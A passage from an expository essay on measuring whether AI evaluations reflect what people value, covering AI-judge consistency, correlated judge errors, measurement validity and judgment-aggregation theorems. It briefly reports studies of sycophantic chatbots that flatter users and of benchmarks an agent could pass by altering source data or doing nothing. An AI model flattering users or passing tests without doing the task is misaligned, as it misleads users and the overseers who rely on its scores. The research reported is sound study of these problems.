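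However, without a true ranking, the statistical argument that the most repeatable rule is the most accurate no longer holds. With a repeatable rule, the result from a sample is close to the result if everyone took part, but that full result can differ between rules. In the earlier profile of 23 voters, Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs each chose a different winner. If 23 million voters were split in the same proportions, random halves of them would almost never differ enough to change any of the three results. All three rules would be almost perfectly repeatable but would still choose different winners.

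Similarly, when Berker and colleagues tested rules on real ballots from US city elections, repeatability gave no reason to prefer one rule to another in ten of the elections. They left those ten out of their chart because every rule they tried gave consistent results on every split of the ballots.

Comparing two halves of the evaluators also can't detect a bias in who was recruited. If a developer recruits only young contractors, both halves consist of young contractors. The two halves' rankings may match closely but differ from those of the older people who will also use the system.

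### A judge that repeats itself

Developers can test an AI judge's repeatability by asking it to score the same answer again. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) compared AI judges' repeatability with their agreement with people. A small GPT-2 model gave three answers to each of 100 questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100. Two open-weight judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then scored every answer three times with the same written rubric.

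| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average gap from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

A correlation of 1 means that a judge's scores have a perfect positive linear relation to the human scores, and 0 means they have no linear relation. LLaMA was the more repeatable judge but was less accurate on every measure. Its scores for an answer typically varied by about 0.3 points between runs, which is negligible next to its average bias of 23 points.

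The low correlations show that the judges also disagreed with people about which answers were better, since overscoring every answer by the same amount would not change their ranking. In mathematics, LLaMA's correlation with the human scores was only 0.026.

Noise in the human scores can't explain much of this, because the average correlation between any two of the nine people's scores was 0.967. This agreement is a kind of repeatability, and it shows that the nine judged by the same stable standard, though not that other people would share it.

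The study covers two small judges and one weak model's answers, so it provides little evidence about how larger judges perform. It does clearly show that a judge can be highly repeatable without being very accurate, so accuracy can't be inferred from repeatability alone.

Rerunning a judge on identical input is an easy test, because a model with its randomness switched off should pass even if its judgments are poor. A harder test is to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight large models as judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each judge saw pairs of chatbot responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared, then saw the same pairs with the order swapped. On average, the judges failed to keep the same underlying verdict in 31% of cases, and even the most consistent judge failed in 24%.

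### Judges that agree with one another

Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. If they make the same mistakes, they agree more often, but combining them is no more accurate than using one. Suppose each judge answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. The table shows what happens as the judges' errors become more correlated, assuming for simplicity that they all give the same answer on some fraction of questions and err independently on the rest.

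| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges agree | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Their shared answer is right | 84% | 77% | 70% |
| A majority of three is right | 78% | 75% | 70% |

Agreement rises from left to right but becomes weaker evidence, even though no individual judge gets better or worse. Someone who saw only the first row would trust the wrong panel.

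A standard formula converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges have errors of equal variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An independent panel would achieve the same variance with this many judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which made the panel equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In many of these shared mistakes, the judges marked a contradiction where the reference label had none. Some of the reference labels may be wrong, in which case the judges were right on those items.

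Adding judges of the same kind would hardly help, because as n grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 at that correlation.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and the same reduction applies when all ten agree. When ten judges vote on each of 100 pairs of responses, a statistical test that counts the votes as 1,000 separate observations can find a difference that disappears when each pair counts once.

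Using judges from different model families reduces shared errors somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate shared errors, so a developer can't assume that judges from different companies are independent.

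In the advertising study, annotators compared the same pairs of responses as the judges and answered six questions about each pair, such as which response read more naturally and which they preferred overall. They could also declare a tie. Ai and colleagues then measured how often various judges gave the same answer as the annotators on conversations held back for testing. One judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model they had trained on the annotators' comparisons from the study's other conversations.

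| Judge | Advertisement labelled | Advertisement unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Best single untrained judge | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of eight untrained judges | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The majority vote did no better than the best single judge. The trained model did better than both, even though it had started well below them, and its lead over the majority vote was too large to attribute to chance.

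One reason may be that most of the untrained judges had the same mistaken preference. When the advertisement carried no label, people preferred it late in the response but before the end, while seven of the eight judges preferred it at the very end. Voting can't correct an error that most of the voters share, whereas the trained model could learn people's preference from their answers.

The trained model learned from roughly thirty annotators in each condition and was tested on answers from the same pool. Its advantage therefore shows that it learned what those people preferred, but not whether those annotators resemble the chatbot's eventual users. Even after training, the model answered nearly half the questions incorrectly.

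AI judges' agreement with people is also harder to interpret when people disagree with each other. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges and two human researchers compare research proposals. The AI judges matched a human verdict exactly in about 64% of comparisons, while the two humans matched each other in only 44%. Most of the mismatches arose because one side declared a tie and the other didn't. Agreement between AI and human judges rises to over 90% if only opposite preferences count as disagreement, so the result depends heavily on how a study treats ties.

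Disagreement among judges is still a useful warning, because judges who give different answers to the same question can't all match the same person. In the advertising study with labelled advertisements, the eight judges agreed least about which advertisement people would be more likely to click, and their accuracy on that question averaged only 37%. They agreed much more about which response read more naturally, and averaged 54%. But they agreed most about which advertisement was easier to notice, where their accuracy averaged 49%.

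## What it takes to measure what stakeholders value

Studies that compare AI judges with people usually treat the people's answers as correct. Whether those answers are correct depends on what the result is supposed to measure, and "what stakeholders value" can mean several things.

To test the claim that a rule's output measures what stakeholders value, someone first has to say who the stakeholders are, which options the claim covers, what makes an option good by one stakeholder's standard, and how many people's standards combine into one for the group. Write vᵢ(x) for how good option x is by stakeholder i's standard, and G for the way of combining these values. The exact claim is then that the rule ranks x above y whenever

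G(v₁(x), …, vₙ(x)) > G(v₁(y), …, vₙ(y))

and that it would reverse the ranking if the stakeholders' values reversed the inequality.

No real rule will rank every pair of options as stakeholders would, so the claim that a rule measures what they value also needs a standard of accuracy, which depends on the use. Someone choosing between two models needs the rule to get only that pair right, while a reward model has to rank huge numbers of responses that no evaluator has seen.

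### What one person values

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her job application is ready to send. One answer praises the application, and another points out that it ignores two of the employer's requirements. She prefers the praise when she reads the two answers, but she would reject it on reflection. Which answer is better depends on whether the aim is to measure her immediate preference or her judgment on reflection.

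| Target | Question it raises | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported preference | Which answer does she pick when asked? | Praise |
| Considered judgment | After thinking it over, how does she believe an adviser should answer? | Criticism |
| Preference under better information | Which would she pick if she knew how the employer would react? | Criticism |
| Welfare | Which answer makes her life go better? | Criticism, if it helps her get a job that suits her |
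| Norms for the role | What should an assistant do when someone asks for feedback? | Criticism |

The last four targets agree here, but they can also differ. If the employer has already filled the post, acting on the criticism would take her an evening and gain her nothing. If she knew this, she might prefer the praise, and it might be better for her. She could still believe that advisers should be honest, and honesty could still be the right norm for an assistant.

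In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes similar targets for AI alignment and finds problems with most of them. People's choices can harm them, and people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve. Better information corrects some mistakes, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Using welfare as the target avoids many of these problems, but it doesn't settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's.

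There is good evidence that people often favour flattery. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated answers that affirmed their views 9% higher in quality than other answers. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again, although such answers could worsen their judgment.

The reasons people give for their choices suggest what those choices measure. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer would therefore be wrong to treat these choices as a measure of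 usefulness.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under different instructions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The model's final accuracy was 81.9% when the instructions put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when they strongly favoured agreement. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the model. They rated the most accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable one, and were also less satisfied with it. These ratings don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, because accuracy was measured in a different task and people may have disliked the accurate version's tone.

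*RLHS* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, because the same people gave two ratings. Participants used a chatbot while deciding whether to buy something, rated their satisfaction, then received hindsight information and rated their long-term satisfaction. Ratings fell after the new information when developers had trained the chatbot on immediate feedback, but not significantly when they had trained it on simulated hindsight. The immediate ratings were therefore a biased measure of what people would think once they knew more, and training on them carried that bias into the chatbot's behaviour.

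### Should preferences be the target?

IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, writes that most widely deployed AI systems rest on the assumption that matching people's preferences means matching their values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this assumption is wrong.

A preference ranks two options but leaves out the person's reasons. Two people might prefer the same answer, one because it is short and the other because it is cautious. They would disagree about a long, cautious answer.

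A person may also have no preference between two options without regarding them as equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. If the two were exactly tied, a small pay rise in the second country would be enough to make someone choose it, but for many people it wouldn't be. A coherent ranking has to be complete, so it must either rank one option above the other or rank them as equal, and both would misrepresent this person's values.

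Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system meant to satisfy them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only standard, a system that respects people looks the same as one that changes what they want. A chatbot could raise its satisfaction score by teaching its users to expect praise.

Finally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that developers often ask evaluators which response is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one they personally want. The answers are evidence about a standard for assistants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the target should be such standards, negotiated by everyone with a stake, rather than preferences, which they consider useful evidence of values.

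Preferences have two advantages, however. Developers can observe them by asking people or watching what they choose, and relying on them leaves authority with the person. If a developer trains the chatbot to criticise the job application because the applicant would want this on reflection, the developer has overruled the only choice she actually made.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, raise a similar objection to economists who try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without their mistakes. They argue that these economists imagine a rational agent trapped inside each person's psychology and give that agent authority over the person's interests. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* tries to answer this objection and four others. Deferring to people's actual choices is also difficult, because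 those choices can vary with context. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, examines whether economists can measure welfare without paternalism when preferences are this unstable.

Preferences are good evidence because they are easy to observe, but that doesn't make them the right target. The argument from authority is stronger, but a developer can often answer it by giving the person more information and asking again, as the hindsight study did, so that the better-informed verdict is her own. The argument still holds when a developer only predicts what people would say, as in training on simulated hindsight.

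### What a group values

Even if everyone agrees on what makes an option good for one person, people can make different claims about a result for a group. They may claim that it gives the highest average benefit, agrees with the majority, or represents each subgroup fairly.

Suppose six experts and four beginners use a chatbot that explains software, and its developer has to choose one style of explanation for everyone. The table shows how well each style serves each person on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose also that a point means as much to a beginner as to an expert. Whether it does is a separate problem in measuring welfare.

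| Style | Each expert | Each beginner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Technical | 7 | 1 | 4.6 |

Plain explanations have the highest average, but a majority of six to four prefers technical to mixed and mixed to plain, which is the reverse of the ranking by average. The Borda count gives the same ranking as the majority, with 12 points for technical, 10 for mixed and 8 for plain. If fair representation means doing as well as possible for the group that does worst, mixed is best, because nobody gets less than 6. All these rankings are coherent, and each style comes first under one of the three claims.

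Fair representation can also mean that each group gets its way in proportion to its size. If the same ten people split the same way on ten choices, majority voting would give the experts their favourite every time, while a proportional system would give the beginners theirs four times. Checking for this kind of fairness requires more than a single ranking.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe cases where counting everyone equally could do harm. If most evaluators don't notice certain demeaning images or antisemitic tropes, combining their judgments will let this material through. A developer could instead recruit the people most affected by such content, who may also understand its effects better.

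Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish the rule that combines the evaluations from the standard that the result should meet. The two can take different forms. A developer who wants the highest average benefit might do better with the median rating than the mean if a few evaluators exaggerate. The developer would then be choosing the median because of evidence about how people report their values, and the standard would still be the average.

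### From values to a decision

In measurement theory, which grew out of psychological and educational testing, "validity" means how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. A leaderboard could therefore be valid as a measure of mathematical skill but invalid as a guide to which model a hospital should use.

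Hua and colleagues also draw on the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who described the path from a performance to a conclusion as a chain of inferences, each needing its own evidence. When a score is supposed to measure what stakeholders value, the chain has four links:

1. From values to reports. What people say must reflect what they value. This link fails if beginners give technical explanations high ratings because they sound impressive.
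2. From reports to a sample. The evaluators' reports must resemble the reports that all the stakeholders would give.
3. From the sample, through the rule, to a score. The rule must combine the reports in a way that fits the claim about the group. **This is the only link that coherence concerns.**
4. From the score to a decision. A higher score must be a good reason for the choice someone makes with it. The best style for explaining software may be a poor one for medical advice.

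Coherence establishes only part of the third link. In the software example, the average and the majority vote both produce coherent rankings, but only the average suits a developer who wants the highest average benefit. Repeatability is also relevant to the second link, but a repeatable result can still reflect a bias in how the developer recruits evaluators.

A failure at one link can make the result wrong even if the others are perfect. Suppose the developer recruits nine experts and one beginner, who all report accurately, and averages their scores. Technical explanations now score 6.4, mixed 6.0 and plain 5.5, which reverses the correct ranking by average. The result is as coherent as before, and another panel with the same mix would give the same ranking.

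Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, suggests that the shares of valid signal kept at successive stages multiply, so three stages that keep 70%, 80% and 75% together keep at most 42%. Caban offers this as a heuristic, not a theorem. It doesn't fit every case, because errors at different stages might partly cancel and, as the panel of nine experts shows, a single error can reverse a ranking.

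### Evidence for validity

Caban distinguishes three kinds of validity. One is content validity, which concerns whether an evaluation covers everything it claims to cover. Hua and colleagues found a clear failure of this kind in APEX-SWE, a benchmark for AI agents that do software engineering. One task asks the agent to upload a table of users. Six automated tests check, for example, that the program runs and saves a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with the original table. In 13 of the benchmark's 25 public integration tasks, an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test. Similarly, a ranking that leaves out privacy has poor content validity as a measure of what privacy-conscious users value.

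Criterion validity is the extent to which a score agrees with separate evidence of the same thing, collected at the same time as the score or later. For the software chatbot, a developer could check whether the style with the highest score helps people solve more problems on their own a month later. This would be good evidence if users want to learn to solve problems themselves, but weak evidence if they mainly want quick answers.

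A score with construct validity should rise and fall with other measures of its target, and not with measures of unrelated things. The Human Aging ranking does badly by this standard because it matches the order of trivial differences in answer length. Caban also cites a test in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Rerunning that test would probably give the same result, but a passing score is poor evidence that an agent can book a flight.

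In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well AI benchmarks meet such standards, which they group under the term "construct validity". They searched 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences and selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts recorded what each benchmark's creators said it measured, which tasks they used, how they scored them, and what evidence they gave.

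| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Chose all test items because they were readily available | 12.3% |
| Chose some test items for that reason | 27.0% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of its kind | 35.2% |
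| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the articles that defined their target, 47.8% used a contested definition, so only about 41% of all articles gave a widely accepted one. Alignment benchmarks, which test for qualities such as harmlessness, often had contested definitions. The 53.4% figure is also generous, since it includes articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

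These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers assessed a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, the review shows that nearly half of the benchmarks came without any argument that they measured their target. Most of those targets were abilities, such as reasoning or writing code, so someone who uses the scores to measure what stakeholders value also needs evidence of how much stakeholders value those abilities. Only 13.0% of the benchmarks used human ratings to score any of their tasks, and those raters may not have been stakeholders.

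### The procedural view

The argument so far depends on there being a fact about what a group values, which a score can match or miss. On the procedural view, there is no such fact to measure, and a result is legitimate because the procedure that produced it was fair. For example, the winner of a fair election has a right to the office even if the loser would have governed better.

Gabriel argues that because people hold reasonable but conflicting moral beliefs, the main task is to find fair ways of choosing principles for AI rather than to discover the true moral theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also base the standards for AI systems on fair and impartial agreement, because they doubt that people will ever accept a single scale for ranking all outcomes.

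If the procedural view is right, an aggregation rule should be judged by whether the stakeholders had a fair part in choosing and applying it. This answers the argument that coherent rules can produce different winners. On this view, the winner under any of the three rules in the earlier profile of 23 voters could be legitimate if the group had fairly adopted that rule beforehand.

Consistency would then matter as part of fairness, because coherence limits a chairperson's power over the result and repeatability limits the role of luck. Even together, they don't make a rule fair, because a rule that always adopts one person's evaluation can be both coherent and repeatable.

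People also disagree about what makes a procedure fair. If equal votes are enough, the software chatbot's users could legitimately choose technical explanations. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a stricter test, which requires that nobody affected could reasonably reject the standards behind the result. The beginners have a strong case for rejecting technical explanations, because if the chatbot switched to mixed ones, each expert would lose one point and each beginner would gain five.

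The procedural view gives little support to most leaderboards and reward models, because the people they affect rarely had a say in the procedure. A developer who got their fair agreement could call the result legitimate, but that alone wouldn't justify advertising the score as a measure of how much people value the model.

The view also doesn't remove the need for measurement. Gabriel wants principles that people would endorse on reflection, and whether they would is a question of fact. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow AI systems to follow norms that people would agree to, even if they never have. Someone still has to estimate what people would accept, usually from the reports of a sample, and the estimate can go wrong at any of the same four links.

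## When coherence conflicts with individual judgments

Estimating what people would accept usually requires answering several linked questions, such as how often a model causes harm and how much harm its users would tolerate. A panel's answers to these questions can contradict one another even when each member's answers are coherent. The panel must then either leave the contradiction in place or overrule most of its members on at least one question.

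Suppose three reviewers have to decide whether a developer should release a model. They agree that it should if and only if the model is both accurate and safe.

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer applies the release condition correctly. Yet majorities think that the model is accurate, that it is safe, and that the developer shouldn't release it, which breaks the condition all three reviewers accept. This can happen because reviewers 1 and 2 form the majority for accuracy, while reviewers 1 and 3 form the majority for safety, so only reviewer 1 belongs to both.

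Premise-based voting restores coherence. The reviewers vote on accuracy and safety, and the panel draws the conclusion that follows. It therefore releases a model that two of the three reviewers would hold back. Under conclusion-based voting, the reviewers vote only on release. The panel then does what most of them think it should, but it can't give coherent reasons, because most of them think the model is accurate and most think it is safe.

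The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts, where several judges may have to decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant breached it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, since it can affect any group that bases its judgments on reasons.

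With three premises, premise-based voting can even produce a decision that everyone opposes. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They think they should do so only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can afford the loss. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so premise-based voting imposes it.

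### The original impossibility theorem

List and Pettit asked whether some other rule could avoid the problem. They considered rules that meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every combination of coherent individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for every statement.

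A theorem shows that no such rule always gives a coherent result. It applies to any group of two or more people who judge two independent statements and whether both are true.

The three reviewers illustrate the proof, since two of them support each of the statements "the model is accurate", "the model is safe" and "the model isn't both accurate and safe". Anonymity and systematicity require the same verdict on statements with equal support, so the panel must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them all, because the panel would then have to accept that the model is both accurate and safe while denying that it is accurate.

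Adding one reviewer who says yes to everything and another who says no to everything keeps support for the three statements equal, so the argument extends to every larger odd panel. In an even panel, half the members can accept the statement that the model is both accurate and safe while the other half reject it. The statement and its negation then have equal support, so the panel must accept both or neither.

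A group can avoid incoherent judgments by giving something up. If reviewers differ only in strictness (for example, yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no and no-no-no), the majority judgments match the middle reviewer's and are therefore coherent, but the group can't count on its members differing only in this way. It could give up anonymity and let one member decide, or give up systematicity and vote only on the premises. It could also leave some questions open. With three questions, requiring more than two-thirds support for any answer prevents contradictions, but the panel in the example would then reach no judgment on any of them.

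### Why a group should be coherent at all

List and Pettit argue that groups need coherent judgments to pursue their purposes over time, since contradictory judgments are hard to act on. A party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending can't sensibly ignore those votes when it decides in September whether to cut other spending.

Pettit also argues that a group should be accountable to the people its decisions affect, who should be able to ask for its reasons and challenge them. Suppose the developer appeals against the panel's refusal, and the panel replies that the model is accurate and safe but still won't be approved. The panel has then given no reason that the developer could challenge. Moen likewise argues in *Collectivizing Public Reason* that a group with inconsistent judgments fails to give a reason for its decision. A panel therefore has good reason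 to make its judgments coherent, but these arguments don't show why anyone else should believe those judgments.

Pettit also objects that conclusion-based voting makes the result depend on how much the majorities for different premises overlap, and that this overlap isn't itself a reason for or against anything. That may be right when the aim is accountability. But the people in the overlap are the ones who think the model meets both requirements, so anyone who wants to know how many people find the model acceptable has to count them.

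Pettit discusses a harder case, in which a court must grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither. A majority rejects each ground, so premise-based voting denies the retrial, although two of the three judges think the appellant deserves one.

He agrees that denying the retrial looks wrong, and suggests ways for the court to grant it and stay coherent. For example, the court could dismiss a ground for retrial only if all the judges reject that ground, because the error it most wants to avoid is denying a retrial to someone who deserves one. This is sensible, but it relies on a judgment about which error is worse, and the court can't get that judgment from coherence.

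### Linked estimates

Dietrich and List (2026) show in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the problem extends to numerical estimates. In their example, three experts forecast a country's productivity, employment and GDP.

| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
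| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Mean | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

GDP has to equal GDP per worker times the number of workers. Each expert's estimates satisfy this, but the combined estimates don't. Multiplying the median estimates of GDP per worker and employment gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. Multiplying the means gives 3,090 billion, while the mean estimate of GDP is 3,016 billion.

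Their Theorem 1 states that for any "non-simple" problem, no rule meets all six of these conditions:

- Universality: the rule accepts every combination of coherent individual answers.
- Collective rationality: the group's answers are always coherent.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person gives which answers.
- Pairwise neutrality: when the group splits between two complete sets of answers, the rule favours neither set. If a faction wins when it backs one set, it would also win if the two factions swapped sets.
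- Issuewise independence: the group's answer to a question depends only on individuals' answers to that question.
- Reinforcement monotonicity: if one person switches to the group's answers, the group's answers stay the same.

A problem is non-simple if it has three or more answers that can't all be true, but if any one were dropped, the rest could be. "Accurate", "safe" and "don't release" are such answers, as are the three medians in the GDP example.

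Taking the median for each question violates only collective rationality. Letting one person decide violates only anonymity. Adopting the complete set of answers that most people submit violates issuewise independence. The mean violates both collective rationality and reinforcement monotonicity. If half the group says 10 and half says 20, the mean is 15, but it rises if someone switches from 10 to 15.

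Replacing firm judgments with weaker ones doesn't always help. In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) studied statements about what must or may be true. They proved that for some sets of these statements, any rule that respects unanimity and treats acceptance and rejection alike must copy one person's judgments.

Degrees of confidence work better than yes-or-no judgments. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) combines people's probabilities by a weighted average, which always gives coherent probabilities. If each reviewer's yes counts as 100% and each no as 0%, the average confidence is 67% that the model is accurate, 67% that it is safe and 33% that it is both, and these figures are compatible. But the panel still has to choose how much confidence it needs before release, and the average is coherent for any choice of weights,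 including one that gives a single person all the weight.

### Strategic misreporting

Issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity protect against dishonest answers. Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if someone can ever move the group's answer to a question towards their own sincere answer by misreporting their judgments. Their Theorem 2 shows that a rule that satisfies universality can avoid manipulation only if it meets both conditions. Together with Theorem 1, this implies Theorem 3, which states that for non-simple problems, every rule that satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality is manipulable.

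Premise-based voting lacks issuewise independence, so a reviewer can change the outcome by misreporting a judgment. Reviewer 2 thinks the model is accurate but unsafe. By falsely reporting that it is inaccurate, reviewer 2 can create a majority for that judgment and block the release. The record then contains a majority judgment that the model is inaccurate, although only reviewer 3 believes it.

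The mean lacks reinforcement monotonicity, so an expert can gain by exaggerating. Expert 1 thinks productivity will be 116,000 euros and can raise the mean to that figure by reporting 155,000. Exaggerating gains nothing with the median, because any report above 106,000 leaves it unchanged and a lower report can only reduce it.

Dietrich and List note that whether people use such opportunities depends on how much they know about others' judgments and whether they care about being truthful.

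### When the median finds the truth

Condorcet's jury theorem was the first result about when a group's judgment will be correct. If voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same chance above 50% of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

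In their Theorem 4, Dietrich and List extend this result to numerical answers and to any number of linked questions, using the median of each set of answers. They make three assumptions:

- Independence: given the true answers, one person's judgments carry no information about another's.
- Homogeneity: everyone has the same probability of giving each possible set of answers.
- Competence: on every question, whatever the truth, each person has a better than 50% chance of not answering too low and a better than 50% chance of not answering too high.

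People can be competent in this sense without being right often. Someone who answers too low 45% of the time, too high 45% of the time and exactly right 10% of the time is competent. In a large enough group of such people, the median is almost certain to be exactly right. In one real group, about 800 visitors to an English fair guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

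Homogeneity is the easiest assumption to weaken, because even if people differ, the median's chance of being right still approaches certainty as long as they are competent on average. Independence is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that even a secret ballot doesn't secure it, because voters may rely on the same evidence. Reviewers who all read the same flawed safety test, for example, will tend to make the same mistake.

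A theorist can restore independence by asking how people judge given a fixed body of shared evidence. But then competence becomes implausible, because misleading evidence makes each person more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and List therefore assume only a tendency to be competent. People's chance of not answering too low must exceed 50% by any given margin at least as often as it falls short of 50% by that margin, and likewise for not answering too high. Theorem 5 shows that under this assumption larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy usually levels off below 100%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) had already proved a similar result for majority decisions.

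For example, suppose the safety test is sound 80% of the time and misleading 20% of the time. Each reviewer has a 60% chance of being right when the test is sound and a 40% chance when it is misleading. Overall, one reviewer is right 56% of the time, a majority of 11 about 65%, and a majority of a huge panel about 80%. But the huge panel is almost certain to be wrong when the test is misleading.

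Panels of AI judges can be much less accurate than they would be if their members erred independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimated that with independent errors, the majority vote of its nine judges would have matched the human majority label on about 94% of items, but the actual vote matched on 72%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

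### Tracking brings coherence, but coherence doesn't bring tracking

The true answers to linked questions can't contradict one another. So if the assumptions of Theorem 4 hold and the medians in a large group are almost certainly right on every question, they are almost certainly coherent too. A rule that tracks the truth becomes coherent in the limit, even though it doesn't require coherence.

The reverse doesn't hold. Premise-based voting gives a coherent result even if the reviewers never look at the model and decide by tossing coins.

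Incoherence is still a useful warning, because at least one of the panel's judgments must be false. But a rule can remove the incoherence without correcting the error. Suppose the model is accurate but unsafe, and the majority is wrong only about safety. Premise-based voting makes the judgments coherent by reversing the correct verdict on release, so the panel is now wrong about both safety and release.

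Enforcing coherence can also make good estimates worse. Suppose that in the GDP example the true figures are 108,000 euros per worker, 26.5 million workers and a GDP of 2,862 billion euros. All three medians are within 2% of the truth, although they are inconsistent with one another. Replacing the median GDP with the product of the other two medians gives 2,756 billion, which is nearly 4% too low.

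### Should each question stand alone?

The dilemma may come from an unreasonable demand. Dietrich and List themselves ask why the group's estimate of GDP should ignore what people think about productivity and employment, which seem relevant. Similarly, each vote against release rests on a premise that most reviewers reject. Reviewer 2 thinks the model is unsafe, and reviewer 3 thinks it is inaccurate. If accuracy and safety are matters of fact, the panel has some reason to discount both votes.

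The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose each of three reviewers has an independent 70% chance of being right about accuracy and the same chance of being right about safety.

| Chance that the panel releases the model | Premise-based voting | Conclusion-based voting |
|---|---|---|
| Model is accurate and safe | 61% | 49% |
| Model is accurate but unsafe | 17% | 11% |

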